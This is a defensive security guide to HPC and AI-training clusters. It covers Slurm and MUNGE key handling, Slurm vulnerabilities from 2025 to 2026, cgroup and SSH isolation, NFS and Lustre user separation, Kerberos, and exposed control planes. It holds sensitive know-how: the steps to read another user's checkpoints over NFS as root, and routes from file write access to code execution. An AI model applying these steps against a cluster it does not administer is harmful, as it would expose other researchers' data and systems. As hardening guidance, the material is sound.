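The Coordinator role suits a professor or project manager who should control one group's use of the cluster and nothing else. CVE-2025-43904 let a Coordinator exceed that limit by adding a user with elevated privileges, up to Administrator. In SchedMD's announcement of the fix, Wickberg credits Sekou Diakite of HPE with reporting the flaw.

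Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-43904* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 4.2 out of 10 and rates its impact on confidentiality and integrity as low. The flaw matters little on a cluster without Coordinators, but the score seems too low for a cluster with many, since an Administrator can control the whole scheduler. Whoever installs the fix should also list everyone with elevated privileges, because the update may not undo earlier promotions.

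Anyone who can write directly to the MySQL or MariaDB database could change the same levels, including their own, without using Slurm. The database password therefore needs the same protection as the keys.

### Keys in Kubernetes Secrets

When Slurm runs inside Kubernetes, an attacker may not need a shell in the slurmctld pod to get its keys. The Slurm Operator requires JWTs as well as auth/slurm, so there are two keys to protect. For clusters that are partly outside Kubernetes, SchedMD's *Hybrid* tells administrators to store both keys as Secrets, the Kubernetes objects for passwords and keys, in the slurm namespace. Any identity that RBAC allows to read Secrets in that namespace can take both keys and pose as any Slurm user. The cluster's physical nodes are also at risk because they use the same keys.

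The example database in SchedMD's *Installation Guide* also stores its passwords in Secrets in this namespace. An identity that can read those Secrets and connect to the database could give a Slurm user Administrator privileges.

The Slurm Operator also sets use_client_ids. SchedMD's *Architecture* explains that with this option, Slurm can authenticate users without looking them up in the operating system or in LDAP, a common type of user directory. This is convenient for containers, which then don't have to connect to the directory. But it also makes Slurm rely even more on the key, because Slurm may have no separate record to check a forged identity against.

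SchedMD's installation commands put the operator in a namespace called slinky and the Slurm cluster in one called slurm. Red Hat's (2026) guide to running Slurm on OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes, also gives the operator its own namespace. Administrators should keep other workloads out of the slurm namespace, because anyone who can create a pod there can usually give it access to the Secrets stored there.

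By default, the operator watches resources in every namespace. An administrator can restrict it to a list of namespaces, but should check separately that its RBAC permissions are equally narrow.

### PBS, HTCondor and LSF

Other batch schedulers also need a way to learn which user sent a request.

By default, PBS relies on a helper program that runs as root on the user's machine and confirms the user's identity through a low-numbered network port. Only root can normally open such a port, so PBS trusts root on that machine. An attacker with root on a trusted machine can therefore claim to be any user without stealing a key.

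IBM's LSF also uses a helper program, eauth, which encrypts the user's identity with a key. Administrators should set their own key, because the default one is built into the software.

HTCondor supports several authentication methods, including Kerberos, certificates and signed tokens. With tokens, the signing key can stay on a central machine, and each compute node needs only its own token. Someone who takes over a node gets that token but can't create others, which limits the damage better than MUNGE does.

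EGI SVG notes that PBS and HTCondor can also use MUNGE. A site that uses MUNGE with a scheduler other than Slurm should also install the update for CVE-2026-25506, even though OSG said in its notice that the vulnerability applied only to sites that ran Slurm with MUNGE.

### Generating, distributing and rotating keys

MUNGE's mungekey program generates a random key. MUNGE's installation guide recommends running mungekey under the same unprivileged account as munged, so that this account owns the key file. Only that account should be able to read the key or open its directory. If the permissions are too loose, munged refuses to start. Administrators can override this check with the --force option, but they should avoid doing so.

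The administrator then copies the key to every machine over an encrypted connection such as SSH. They should keep it out of shared directories, code repositories and machine images that other people can read. Backups of the machines contain the key too, so they need the same protection.

Debian's MUNGE package generates a new key during installation if it finds none, so machines installed separately end up with different keys. Slurm can send its configuration files to the nodes automatically, but Nielsen (2024) pointed out in *How to get started with auth/slurm?* that this doesn't include the auth/slurm keys. The administrator has to distribute those by other means.

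To replace a MUNGE key, an administrator lets the running jobs finish, stops munged on every machine, installs the new key everywhere and starts munged again. If they change the key on only some machines, those machines and the rest of the cluster reject each other's credentials.

auth/slurm allows a gradual change. Ubuntu's *Key rotation* describes how its Charmed HPC software does this:

1. slurmctld adds a new key to slurm.jwks beside the old one and reloads the configuration across the cluster. Both keys now work.
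2. Each of the other machines replaces its old key with the new one.
3. When all of them have finished, slurmctld removes the old key and reloads the configuration again.

An intruder who has the old key can keep using it until the last step. If they still have root on any machine, they can also read the new key as soon as it arrives there. After an intrusion, the administrator should remove the intruder's access before distributing new keys, and should not let the old and new keys be valid at the same time.

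Slurm supports only one JWT signing key at a time, so the old and new keys cannot overlap. Replacing the key invalidates every token signed with the old one, which is useful after a leak but also interrupts legitimate programs until they get new tokens. API requests that need the accounting database fail until slurmdbd also has the new key.

An administrator can test MUNGE by making a credential on one machine and opening it on another, in both directions. The error messages help to identify the mistake:

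| MUNGE error | Likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| Invalid credential | The machines have different keys, or munged has not restarted since the key changed |
| Expired credential | The machines' clocks disagree, or the credential took too long to arrive |
| Rewound credential | The sender's clock is ahead of the receiver's |
| Replayed credential | The same machine has already opened this credential |
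| Unauthorized credential | The account that tried to open the credential is not the one it was meant for |

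## Limiting what a Slurm job can do

A user who can't forge an identity may still be able to attack a cluster through their own job. The programs that start a job run as root on the compute node and process input from the user. If a bug in one of these programs gives the user root, the user can read the MUNGE key on that node and pose as anyone on the cluster.

### How slurmd starts a job

SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* and SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide* describe the launch of a job step roughly as follows:

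1. slurmd on the first node checks the credential's signature and forwards the request to the other nodes. Each slurmd checks that nobody has cancelled the job in the meantime.
2. If this is the job's first step on the node, slurmd runs the site's Prolog, a script that prepares the node. The script normally runs as root.
3. slurmd starts slurmstepd, also as root.
4. slurmstepd sets up MPI, the standard that the processes of a parallel program use to exchange messages. It then configures the network and places the step in a group of processes that Slurm can track and stop.
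5. slurmstepd changes to the user's UID.
6. It connects the job's input and output, sets environment variables and starts the user's program.

slurmstepd also runs SPANK plugins at various points. SPANK is an interface through which a site can add its own options and code to Slurm.

A bug in code that Slurm runs as root, before it switches to the user's UID, could give the user root access, while a bug in code that runs under the user's UID usually gives them no new access. An attacker could therefore exploit any environment variable, file name or message that Slurm handles before the switch. The risk continues after the switch because slurmd keeps its root access while the job runs, and Slurm does some of the cleanup afterwards as root.

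### Four flaws fixed in September 2026

On 2 September 2026, SchedMD released Slurm 26.05.4, 25.11.8 and 25.05.9 with fixes for eight flaws listed in Wickberg's release announcement. At least five of the flaws are in slurmd or slurmstepd, the programs that run jobs on compute nodes. In four of these, privileged code mishandles a user's input, each time in a different way. The developers' notes in the patches from Debian (2026) describe which checks were missing.

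CVE-2026-65107 was a flaw in sbcast, which copies files to the local disks of a job's nodes. sbcast can send a program together with the shared libraries it needs, and one signed credential covers them all. slurmd checked the credential's signature for the program but not for the libraries. The credential lists the user's groups, so a user could alter that list and write a file somewhere they couldn't normally access, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-65107*. This might be another research team's code directory, if that team's group can write to it. slurmd also failed to reject some invalid file names, which could make it crash.

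CVE-2026-65108 was a flaw in how Slurm handled SPANK options, which reach the job as environment variables. Users control these variables, including the length of their names. slurmstepd, running as root, copied a variable's name into a 1,024-byte buffer without checking its length. A longer name overwrote neighbouring memory, which could crash slurmstepd or perhaps let the user run code as root. The patch shows that the buffer was on the stack, although Debian's *CVE-2026-65108* calls this a heap overflow. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-65108* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. Slurm had a similar problem nine years earlier, when unsafe handling of SPANK variables let users gain root during a prolog or epilog (Rapid7's *CVE-2017-15566* (2017)).

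CVE-2026-65109 was a flaw in how Slurm cleaned up after a finished job. When a job uses Slurm's support for containers that follow OCI, the common standard for container images, slurmstepd creates temporary directories and later removes them as root. The user owned some of those directories and could replace one with a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. slurmstepd did not check for links, so it could delete files in that other location. Debian's *CVE-2026-65109* describes the result broadly as the removal of files outside the attacker's control. The patch suggests a narrower risk, because the cleanup code deleted only empty directories and files with particular names.

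CVE-2026-65168 was a flaw in the socket through which other programs send requests to a running slurmstepd. The sender states the length of each piece of text, and slurmstepd did not check whether that length was negative or far too large. The fix limits names and short messages to 64 KiB. Wickberg mentions only a possible crash, so this was probably the least serious of the four.

The settings described below restrict the user's processes, so they would not have prevented these flaws, which were in Slurm's own code. An administrator has to install the update on every compute node. Cloud customers may have to do this themselves. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) told users of its Cluster Director service to recreate nodes dating from before 27 August, and said images with an older NVIDIA driver would not get the fix for CVE-2026-65107.

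### The PMI2 and PMIx flaw

PMI2 and PMIx help the processes of an MPI program find each other when a job starts. Ubuntu's *USN-8197-1* (April 2026) announced a fix for a flaw in how Slurm handled their messages. slurmd sent data as root without properly checking the user's access, so an ordinary user could make it send data to any Unix socket on the node. Some programs that listen on these sockets accept some commands only from root, so the user might have been able to run code as root.

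The flaw was four years old by then. GCVE's *usn-8197-1* (2026) identifies it as CVE-2022-29501, which Wickberg (2022) disclosed for SchedMD on 4 May 2022. Ubuntu had already published a notice about it, *USN-6458-1* (2023), in October 2023. The 2026 notice covers Ubuntu 14.04, 16.04 and 18.04, whose fixes require an Ubuntu Pro subscription. A cluster running one of these releases could therefore have been vulnerable long after SchedMD fixed the flaw.

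The September 2026 update also fixed how slurmd handles the same type of message. In CVE-2026-65138, slurmd accepted a stated data length without checking it against the amount of data received, and a message with no address could crash the daemon.

### Settings and tests

Slurm's other protections depend on configuration, and a setting may have no effect if something it needs is missing. Administrators should therefore run these tests from ordinary accounts and repeat them after each upgrade.

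| Protection | What an ordinary user may see without it | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU limit | A job that requested one GPU can use all of them | In a one-GPU job, unset CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES and list the GPUs. Only one should appear |
| Memory limit | A job can use more memory than it requested, and other jobs on the node may crash | Request 4 GB and try to fill 8 GB. The kernel should kill the process |
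| pam_slurm_adopt | SSH opens a shell on any compute node | Connect to a node without a job there, which should fail. Then connect with a one-GPU job there and list the GPUs |
| PrivateData | squeue and sacct can show other people's jobs | Run squeue and sacct --allusers while another account has a job. Neither should show it |
| Whole-node allocation | Other users' processes run beside the job | From two accounts, submit small jobs for the same node. The second should wait |
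| Private /tmp and /dev/shm | Files from other jobs are visible | Write a file in each directory. A second account's job on that node should find neither, during the first job or after it |
| GPU cleanup | A GPU has an old process on it, or less free memory than expected | End a job that has a GPU process in the background. The process should disappear |
| Safe prolog and epilog scripts | Text in a job's comment changes what a root script does | Submit a comment with spaces and quotation marks. The script should treat it as plain text |

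### Memory and GPU limits

Slurm enforces limits through cgroups, a Linux kernel feature that restricts what a group of processes can use. According to SchedMD's *cgroup.conf*, the limits on processor cores, memory, swap space and devices are all off by default. Without the device limit, a user who requests one GPU on an eight-GPU node may be able to use all eight. Slurm sets the environment variable CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES to tell the job which GPU to use, but the user can change it.

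The administrator turns the limits on by setting ConstrainCores, ConstrainRAMSpace, ConstrainSwapSpace and ConstrainDevices to "yes" and loading the cgroup plugins in slurm.conf. The memory limits have no effect unless Slurm allocates memory to jobs, which requires one of the CR_*_Memory options. Debian and Ubuntu usually leave the memory cgroup disabled until the administrator enables it in the kernel's startup options.

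A successful GPU test doesn't prove that Slurm is blocking other devices. In SchedMD's *Ticket 6253* (2018), an administrator found that the rules for unallocated GPUs seemed to work, but jobs could still use devices missing from Slurm's configuration. The memory test can also be misleading, because the kernel may kill one process and leave the rest of the step running.

A job without a memory limit can use up its node's memory and crash other jobs there. Memory limits can noticeably reduce the number of short jobs a node completes, but this matters little for training jobs that run for hours. The ordinary limit doesn't cover GPU memory. A newer option, ConstrainDeviceMemory, can limit GPU memory where several jobs share one GPU, but it needs Linux 6.14 or later and a suitable driver.

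### SSH to compute nodes

If a user opens an SSH session directly on a compute node, the session's processes run outside the job's cgroup. Those processes can use another job's GPUs, and Slurm doesn't stop them when the user's job ends. SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* describes a module that refuses users who have no job on the node. If the user does have one, the module places the session in that job, so the job's limits apply and Slurm ends the session when the job ends.

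The pam_slurm_adopt module needs PrologFlags=contain, which creates a separate step for SSH sessions on each node. In *Issues with pam_slurm_adopt*, Greneche (2022) reports having trouble with the module until he added this setting. The module should come last in the account section of the PAM rules for SSH, and no earlier rule should let a user skip its check. It also conflicts with pam_systemd, which the administrator has to disable for SSH logins.

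SchedMD suggests putting a hyphen before the module's entry if Slurm is on a shared filesystem, so that administrators can still log in when the filesystem is down. But the login rules then skip the module whenever its file is missing, so the test should include a newly installed node.

A user whose login is refused sees "Access denied by pam_slurm_adopt: you have no active jobs on this node". On some configurations, administrators see the same message even though their login succeeds, so the tester needs to check whether a shell opens.

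Multi-factor logins can prevent the module from placing a session in a job. The mailing-list thread *slurm_pam_adopt module not working* traces one such failure to keyboard-interactive authentication, which SSH handles in a separate process, and recommends disabling that method on compute nodes. Centres commonly use keyboard-interactive authentication to ask for one-time codes. They can instead ask for the code at the login node or bastion and accept only keys on compute nodes.

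### Hiding other users' jobs

Slurm can show every user the whole queue. Job names, accounts and usage may then reveal which team is training a model and how many GPUs it has. HPC Wiki's *Cluster Data Privacy (Admin Guide)* suggests PrivateData=accounts,users,usage,jobs,events as a starting point. The administrator has to set it in both slurm.conf, which controls what slurmctld shows in squeue, and slurmdbd.conf, which controls the job history in sacct. Testing only squeue would miss a mistake in slurmdbd.conf.

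PrivateData restricts only what Slurm displays. On a shared node, Linux may still show users each other's processes and the full commands that started them, including any passwords in those commands. Since version 25.11, Slurm's namespace/linux plugin can also give each job its own view of processes, according to Jacobsen.

### Whole-node allocation

A partition with OverSubscribe=EXCLUSIVE gives each job a whole node, so one user can't spy on or interfere with another user's running job on the same machine. This setting doesn't protect the rest of the cluster from someone who gains root on the node.

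The OverSubscribe setting is easy to get wrong. In SchedMD's *Ticket 9209* (2020), a site that wanted exclusive allocation reported several jobs on one node. Its partitions had OverSubscribe=NO, which SchedMD explained is not the same as EXCLUSIVE. From Slurm 26.05, sacct can show which option a job used.

How much node sharing improves GPU use depends on the size of the jobs. Suppose a cluster has 12 nodes with eight GPUs each. Eight training jobs each need a full node, and 16 smaller jobs need two GPUs each. If jobs can share nodes, all 24 run at once and use all 96 GPUs.

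With whole-node allocation, the training jobs take eight nodes, leaving room for only four of the smaller jobs at a time. Each small job leaves six GPUs idle, so 24 GPUs, a quarter of the cluster's capacity, go unused. If every small job takes an hour and the training jobs keep running, the last small job finishes after four hours instead of one, and the idle time adds up to 96 GPU-hours.

As a compromise, Slurm's ExclusiveUser option lets one user's jobs share a node but keeps other users out. If the 16 small jobs belong to four researchers with four jobs each, every researcher fills one node and no GPUs sit idle. If they belong to 16 different people, as many GPUs sit idle as with whole-node allocation.

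Large training jobs should have whole nodes, since they fill them anyway. For small jobs, ExclusiveUser is a sensible default where users shouldn't see each other's work. A team whose members already share their data gains less from separation and can reasonably let its members' jobs share nodes if the cgroup limits work.

### Cleaning up between jobs

Even with whole-node allocation, a job may leave files in /tmp or in /dev/shm, an in-memory directory that programs use to share data. The next user of the node may be able to read them, depending on the file permissions.

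The simplest solution is to give each job private versions of both directories. Slurm's older plugin for this is job_container/tmpfs. Its replacement, namespace/linux, was unstable in its first releases because of several bugs, according to SchedMD's *We are pleased to announce the availability of Slurm version 25.11.5*. Sites on the 25.11 series should use at least 25.11.8, which also has the September security fixes.

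Other cleaning belongs in the Epilog, a script that slurmd normally runs as root at the end of a job. The Epilog runs on every node of the allocation, whereas the Prolog by default runs only on nodes where a job step starts. The Epilog can get the list of the job's GPUs from the variable SLURM_JOB_GPUS, check them for leftover processes, restore settings such as clock speeds, and reset the GPUs if no other job is using them. A GPU that reports no memory in use may still contain old data, so the test in the table doesn't prove that the script has erased that data.

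If the Epilog returns an error, Slurm drains the node, which means it sends no new jobs there. The script should therefore return an error when cleaning fails, so that the next user doesn't get an uncleaned node.

### Safe prolog and epilog scripts

A carelessly written Prolog or Epilog script can recreate the kind of flaw that SchedMD fixed in September. These scripts receive values the user chose, including the job's comment, working directory and output file paths. They also run outside the job's cgroup, so the job's limits don't apply to them.

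An example cleanup script from NVIDIA shows the difference between safe and risky input. One line deletes a scratch directory whose name contains the job's ID, which Slurm assigns and the user can't choose. Another line deletes a file in the directory from which the user submitted the job. If a site ran this line as root, the user could use a symbolic link to redirect the deletion, much as in CVE-2026-65109. The script also doesn't quote the directory name, so the shell would treat a name with a space in it as two paths.

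Scripts that run as root should rely on the job ID and UID where possible, quote every other value, and never execute text from the user. For security, Slurm gives these scripts no search path, so they need the full path of every program they call. Only root should be able to change the scripts or the directories that contain them. Work that doesn't need root belongs in TaskProlog, which Slurm runs under the user's UID.

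The scripts also have to handle unexpected input without failing. An error in the Prolog drains the node and requeues the job, on hold by default. If an unusual comment can cause that error, a user could take nodes out of service just by submitting jobs.

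## Separating users on a shared filesystem

Slurm's limits on a job cover the nodes where the job runs, but the job's files are usually on storage that every node shares. An attacker with root on one node can often read another team's model weights from that storage without forging a Slurm credential.

### Why every node has the same files

The nodes of a parallel job often exchange intermediate results and read common datasets, as *Mitigating Shared Storage Congestion Using Control Theory* (2025) explains. Each node therefore mounts the shared storage, so the server's directories appear among its own. On the cluster described in *Dalek* (2025), these include home directories, which gives users the same files on every node. This lets a training job restart from its last checkpoint on different machines and lets a team install its Python environment once for the whole cluster.

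When a program opens a file over NFS, the node's kernel sends a request to the server. In the default security mode, AUTH_SYS, the request states the user's UID, primary group and up to 16 other groups. The server compares these numbers with the file's owner and permissions. Myklebust and Lever point out in *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default* that no authority signs or verifies the numbers in the request. Because AUTH_SYS has no key, an attacker doesn't have to steal one to forge a UID, as they would in Slurm.

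A Linux NFS server requires AUTH_SYS requests to come from a low-numbered port, which ordinary users normally can't open. Without that check, any user could run their own NFS client program and claim any UID. *NFS4 secure port* describes this gap on OneFS, a commercial storage system, after a switch to NFS version 4.

### Reading another user's checkpoints

Suppose an attacker has root on one compute node. A researcher with UID 1002 has no job there but keeps checkpoints on NFS in a directory that only its owner may open.

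1. The attacker tries to open the directory as root, so the node sends UID 0. The server uses root_squash, a default setting that replaces UID 0 with an anonymous user, normally 65534. This user doesn't own the directory, and the server refuses.
2. The attacker starts a program under UID 1002. Linux lets root do this without the researcher's password.
3. The node now sends UID 1002. root_squash doesn't change this number, so the server returns the checkpoints.

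*Real Authentication in NFS* (2006) shows the same steps with a user called jim. *exports(5)*, the Linux manual page for NFS server settings, also warns that root_squash doesn't cover other sensitive users and groups. A stricter option, all_squash, maps every user to the same anonymous account, so it can't be used for private home directories.

root_squash is still worth keeping, because it stops the attacker from changing files that only root may write. It also depends on a correct server. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-12801* describes a flaw that let a client using NFS version 3 reach any subdirectory of an exported directory, regardless of file permissions and root_squash.

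### How write access becomes code execution

An attacker who can pose as the researcher can usually change the researcher's files as well. Some of those files contain code that people later run on other machines.

| What the attacker changes | What happens next |
| --- | --- |
| authorized_keys | The attacker adds their own public key and can sign in as the user, if the login node accepts keys from this file |
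| Shell start-up files | The attacker's code runs when the user next signs in or opens a shell |
| Shared Python environment | The code runs when any team member imports the altered package |
| Module directory, which holds the settings for installed software | The code runs when anyone loads that module |
| Job script | The code runs in the next job submitted with it. Slurm copies the script at submission, but programs that the script calls can still change while the job waits |
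| Checkpoint | The code runs when a program loads the file, if its format allows this |

The danger in checkpoints comes from pickle, a Python format that can call functions while rebuilding saved objects. PyTorch, the most common library for training models, uses pickle in its usual checkpoint format. Since version 2.6, PyTorch loads only tensors and a limited set of other types by default, but a program can turn this protection off. The safetensors format avoids the problem because it stores only arrays and descriptive text.

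The attacker's code gets the permissions of whoever runs it, so an administrator's home directory is an especially valuable target. An attacker who alters a start-up file there could record the administrator's sudo password and gain root on a login node. Administrators should therefore use local home directories on the machines from which they manage the cluster.

Root should own shared software directories, such as the module directory. If an ordinary account with UID 5000 owns one, an attacker with root on a compute node can claim UID 5000 and change it. No group should have write access to these directories, and compute nodes should mount them read-only, with the server enforcing that restriction.

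### Permissions, umask and project groups

File permissions stop ordinary users and people who have stolen an ordinary account, but they can't stop an attacker who claims the owner's UID.

Linux permissions have one digit each for the owner, the group and everyone else. Each digit is the sum of 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for executing a file or entering a directory. Everyone can list and enter a directory with mode 0755. Mode 0750 limits this to the owner and the group, and 0700 to the owner.

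The umask determines the permissions of new files. Programs normally request permissions 0777 for a directory and 0666 for a file, and Linux removes every permission that appears in the umask. A umask of 027 therefore turns 0666 into 0640, not the 0637 that ordinary subtraction would give.

| umask | New directory | New file | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 022 | 0755 | 0644 | Everyone can read |
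| 027 | 0750 | 0640 | The group can read |
| 007 | 0770 | 0660 | The group can read and write |
| 077 | 0700 | 0600 | Only the owner has access |

The effect of 0750 depends on who is in the group. Some sites give all users the same default group, so a home directory with mode 0750 is open to every user on the cluster. Other sites give each user a private group with no other members, which makes 0750 as strict as 0700.

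A team that shares checkpoints needs a project group and a directory owned by that group, with mode 2770. The leading 2 makes new files inherit the project group. If a researcher's umask is 077, colleagues can't read the researcher's new checkpoints. With a umask of 027, they can read them but not edit them. They can still delete a checkpoint and put another in its place, because they can write to the directory. Mode 3770 prevents this by letting only the file's owner or the directory's owner delete or rename a file.

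The default umask matters because few users change it. In *A Distributed File System for a Wide-Area High Performance Computing Infrastructure*, Walker (2010) examined the scratch directories of 1,964 users at a Texas centre with a default umask of 077. Only one user had given their group read and write access. Walker concluded that researchers shared few files during their computations. The result may also show that users kept the default. If so, a site with a umask of 022 would expose many files that nobody had decided to share.

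### Kerberos and its expiring tickets

Kerberos replaces the unverified UID with a ticket, an encrypted credential that a central server issues after the user signs in. With the export option sec=krb5, the NFS server requires proof that the client has a ticket for the user. The krb5i option also checks requests for tampering, and krb5p encrypts them.

With Kerberos, the attacker in the example could still start a program under UID 1002, but the server would refuse its requests because the node would have no ticket for that researcher. An attacker with root could still copy the tickets of users with jobs on the node. Kerberos limits the theft to files those users can access, as long as the export doesn't also accept AUTH_SYS.

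The main drawback of Kerberos is that its tickets expire. At TU Delft, a ticket lasts ten hours and users can renew it for up to seven days. A job that queues for two days and then trains for six would outlast a ticket issued on the day of submission, even if it were renewed regularly. Ohio State University's *Linux Network File System Tips/Usage* warns that long jobs can stop, "probably after exactly 8 hours", when Kerberos treats the user's session as inactive.

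TU Delft uses AUKS, which stores Kerberos tickets centrally and supplies them to Slurm jobs, but users must renew the stored ticket while their jobs wait or run. In SchedMD's *Slurm with kerberos* (2021), a support engineer wrote that they knew of no other tool that connected Slurm with Kerberos, and that SchedMD didn't generally test AUKS.

A keytab is a file that lets a user obtain new Kerberos tickets without a password. PSI, a Swiss research institute, documents the use of keytabs for Slurm jobs that need AFS, another network filesystem. But anyone who copies the keytab can obtain tickets too. If the keytab is in a home directory that the server exports with AUTH_SYS, root on any node can read it and bypass Kerberos.

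Kerberos can also limit how users log in. An administrator in the mailing-list thread *Slurm and Kerberos/GSSAPI* reports that the site's login node needs each user's password to get a ticket. Users therefore can't log in with SSH keys, and VS Code doesn't work smoothly with the cluster.

Myklebust and Lever's standard is a simpler measure that uses TLS to encrypt NFS traffic and can require each node to present a certificate. Requiring certificates keeps unknown machines away from the storage but doesn't authenticate users, so root on an approved node can still claim any UID.

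### Lustre nodemaps and separate exports

In a basic setup, Lustre also accepts the UIDs that nodes send. Its nodemap feature applies rules to a group of nodes, which Lustre normally recognises by network address. The rules can translate UIDs and restrict the nodes to one subdirectory.

The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026) gives each tenant its own range of 100,000 IDs. UID 1002 becomes 101,002 on the server if it comes from the first tenant's nodes, and 201,002 if it comes from the second's. An attacker with root on one of the second tenant's nodes can therefore pose as anyone in that tenant, but can't claim a UID that belongs to the first. In the example commands for the first tenant, the line that blocks unmapped UIDs names the second tenant by mistake, so administrators should correct that line before using the commands.

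Sanger Institute's *Lustre for openstack whitepapers* (2021) describes a simpler mapping that can give all of a project's users the same UID and subdirectory. This suits a team that shares everything, but the server cannot distinguish between the team's members.

*Lustre Nodemap Update* (Buisson, 2024) states that both arrangements guarantee isolation only while the nodes' addresses are trustworthy. Anyone with root access to a node can change its address, so the network has to stop one tenant's nodes from using another tenant's addresses. In a deployment at Uppsala, this required separate virtual networks and up to 78 virtual routers (Buisson, 2018, *Multitenancy*).

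A node can also belong to only one tenant at a time, so an administrator has to either reserve nodes for each tenant or update the nodemap whenever Slurm reassigns a node. *Lustre 2.18 and Beyond* (Dilger, 2026) lists a planned alternative that identifies tenants by a key or Kerberos instead of by address, and lets one node hold keys for several tenants.

An NFS server can similarly export each tenant's directory only to that tenant's nodes. But the server doesn't check by default whether a requested file is inside the exported directory, because the check can cause errors when users rename open files. Giving each tenant a separate filesystem avoids this weakness. The Lustre Collective considers separate filesystems and compute nodes the strongest form of isolation, but says they need more infrastructure and make it harder to shrink a tenant's storage.

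### Encryption and storage that checks identity itself

Encrypting the server's disks protects the data if someone steals the disks, but not if a client sends a false UID, because the server decrypts files for every request it accepts. Encryption on the compute node can help, and Lustre supports it through fscrypt, which encrypts file contents before they leave the node. An attacker on a node without the key can't read the contents, though they may be able to delete the files. The site has to deliver the key to each job's nodes and remove it afterwards, and anyone with root on those nodes can read the data while the key is there.

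A storage server can also do its own identity check. *Managed Lustre* (Wang, 2026) describes GSSIAM, in which a node presents a token when it mounts the filesystem. An outside service verifies the token, and Lustre then limits the connection to one project's files, regardless of the UID in each request. Root on the node could therefore read only that project's files.

GSSIAM doesn't sign or encrypt the later requests, which avoids the overhead that Wang attributes to Kerberos. This makes it promising for training clusters, but Wang gives no performance measurements and expected GSSIAM to arrive in release 2.18. Sites that need protection today have to choose between Kerberos and separate storage.

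### Attempts to separate users on research clusters

The most detailed account of user separation is *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024), by Prout, Reuther and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They argue that almost every user of a research cluster writes software but few are experts in it, so they changed the cluster to limit what users' mistakes could expose.

Each user has a private group, and root owns the top level of every home directory, so users can't open their homes to others. The laboratory also modified the Linux kernel to enforce a mask of 007. Unlike a umask, this mask still applies when a user runs chmod. Users can share files only through approved project groups, whose leaders decide who may join. Support staff can use a separate tool to make common datasets and AI models readable by everyone.

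The laboratory also hides each user's processes from other users, which protected it from a Slurm flaw before that flaw became public. Remaining gaps include file names in shared temporary directories and direct InfiniBand connections. The paper gives no figures for how much less data leaks. The kernel on each node enforces the file mask, so root on that node can bypass it.

Users can also expose data through a notebook or database that accepts network connections. *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2016) describes a firewall that normally allows a connection only between processes of the same user or members of a chosen group. It had no perceptible effect on large transfers. Opening 1,000 to 7,000 short connections took about 90% longer with the firewall. In smaller tests with an extra library, the increase was about 35%. The firewall would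 probably have little effect on training jobs that keep their connections open.

*Secure Platform for Processing Sensitive Data on Shared HPC Systems* (Scheerman, Zarrabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for confidential government data at the Dutch computing centre SURF. The system gives each project its own virtual cluster on the shared supercomputer and keeps the data on a dedicated Lustre filesystem. Staff at the national statistics office check results before export.

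Most tests ran at 92% or more of the supercomputer's normal speed. The exception was parallel writing, which fell to 55% on eight nodes, peaking at 11,622 MB per second. At about that rate, a one-terabyte checkpoint would take 86 seconds to save, compared with roughly 47 at normal speed. The extra time is acceptable for a job that saves once an hour, but it would noticeably slow one that saves every few minutes.

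### Open science, model weights and licensed data

Sharing files widely on a research cluster lets colleagues check each other's results and new students learn from working scripts. It also saves space, because if 40 researchers each kept a private copy of a five-terabyte dataset, the copies would fill 200 terabytes. Prout and colleagues acknowledge that some users find approved groups bureaucratic. Waiting for staff to create a group could be an obstacle for a two-week collaboration.

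These arguments are strongest for data that its owners intend to publish, since an early reader does little harm. If someone copies unreleased model weights even once, the harm can be lasting, because nobody can take the copy back. Researchers who hold licensed or personal data may have promised to limit access, so they can't decide on their own to share it more widely.

A cluster can keep users' files private and still let them share data. A sensible default is private groups with a umask of 027 or 077, a read-only area for open datasets, and a quick way to create project groups. Unreleased weights belong in a directory that only project members can access. File permissions are not enough if theft of the weights would be serious or a licence requires strict separation. Those files need Kerberos, or separate storage and nodes.

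### Checks for users and administrators

A user can run these checks without special access:

| Check | Safe result |
| --- | --- |
| Run ls -ld on the home and checkpoint directories | The last three permission letters are dashes. A plus sign after them means that getfacl will show additional rules |
| Run umask and id | The umask is 077, or 027 if the default group is private |
| Run ls -l on authorized_keys and the shell start-up files | Only the owner can write to them |
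| Ask a colleague outside the project to open the checkpoint directory | Linux refuses |
| On a Kerberos cluster, run klist before submitting a long job | The ticket's renewal period extends beyond the job's expected end, or the site has another way to replace it |

An administrator should use test accounts and files for these:

| Check | Safe result |
| --- | --- |
| Run exportfs -v on the NFS server | Only the intended nodes have access, root_squash is on, and exports that need Kerberos don't also list sec=sys |
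| As root on a compute node, switch to a test account with no ticket there and open its private directory | The server refuses. If it doesn't, root on that node can read any user's files on this export |
| From an ordinary account, connect to the NFS server with a client program that uses a high-numbered port | The server refuses |
| Try to change a test file in the shared software directory from a compute node, as root and then as the account that maintains the software | Both attempts fail |
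| Mount Lustre from a node that belongs to no tenant, then try another tenant's directory from a tenant's node | Both attempts fail |

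## Keeping control planes and job-submission pages off the internet

If an administrator exposes any service in this table to the internet without a working login, an outsider can use it to run code on the cluster without a stolen password or forged UID.

| Endpoint | What a visitor could do without a login | Current default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kubernetes API server | With an administrator's role, read every stored secret and start any pod | Accepts anonymous requests, but reveals only its health and version |
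| kubelet (port 10250) | Run commands in any container on the node | Depends on how the kubelet gets its settings |
| etcd (port 2379) | Read and change all cluster data | Most installers require a client certificate |
| Kubernetes Dashboard | Deploy applications | Asks for a token, but nobody maintains it |
| Kubeflow | Start notebooks and pipelines from any container image | Only reachable inside the cluster, with a default password that anyone can look up |
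| Single Jupyter notebook server | Run code with the notebook's permissions | Asks for a random token |
| JupyterHub on Kubernetes | Start a notebook and run code in it | Accepts any user name and password |
| Open OnDemand | Open a user's files and submit jobs | Does nothing until the administrator sets up a login |

### Defaults that need attention

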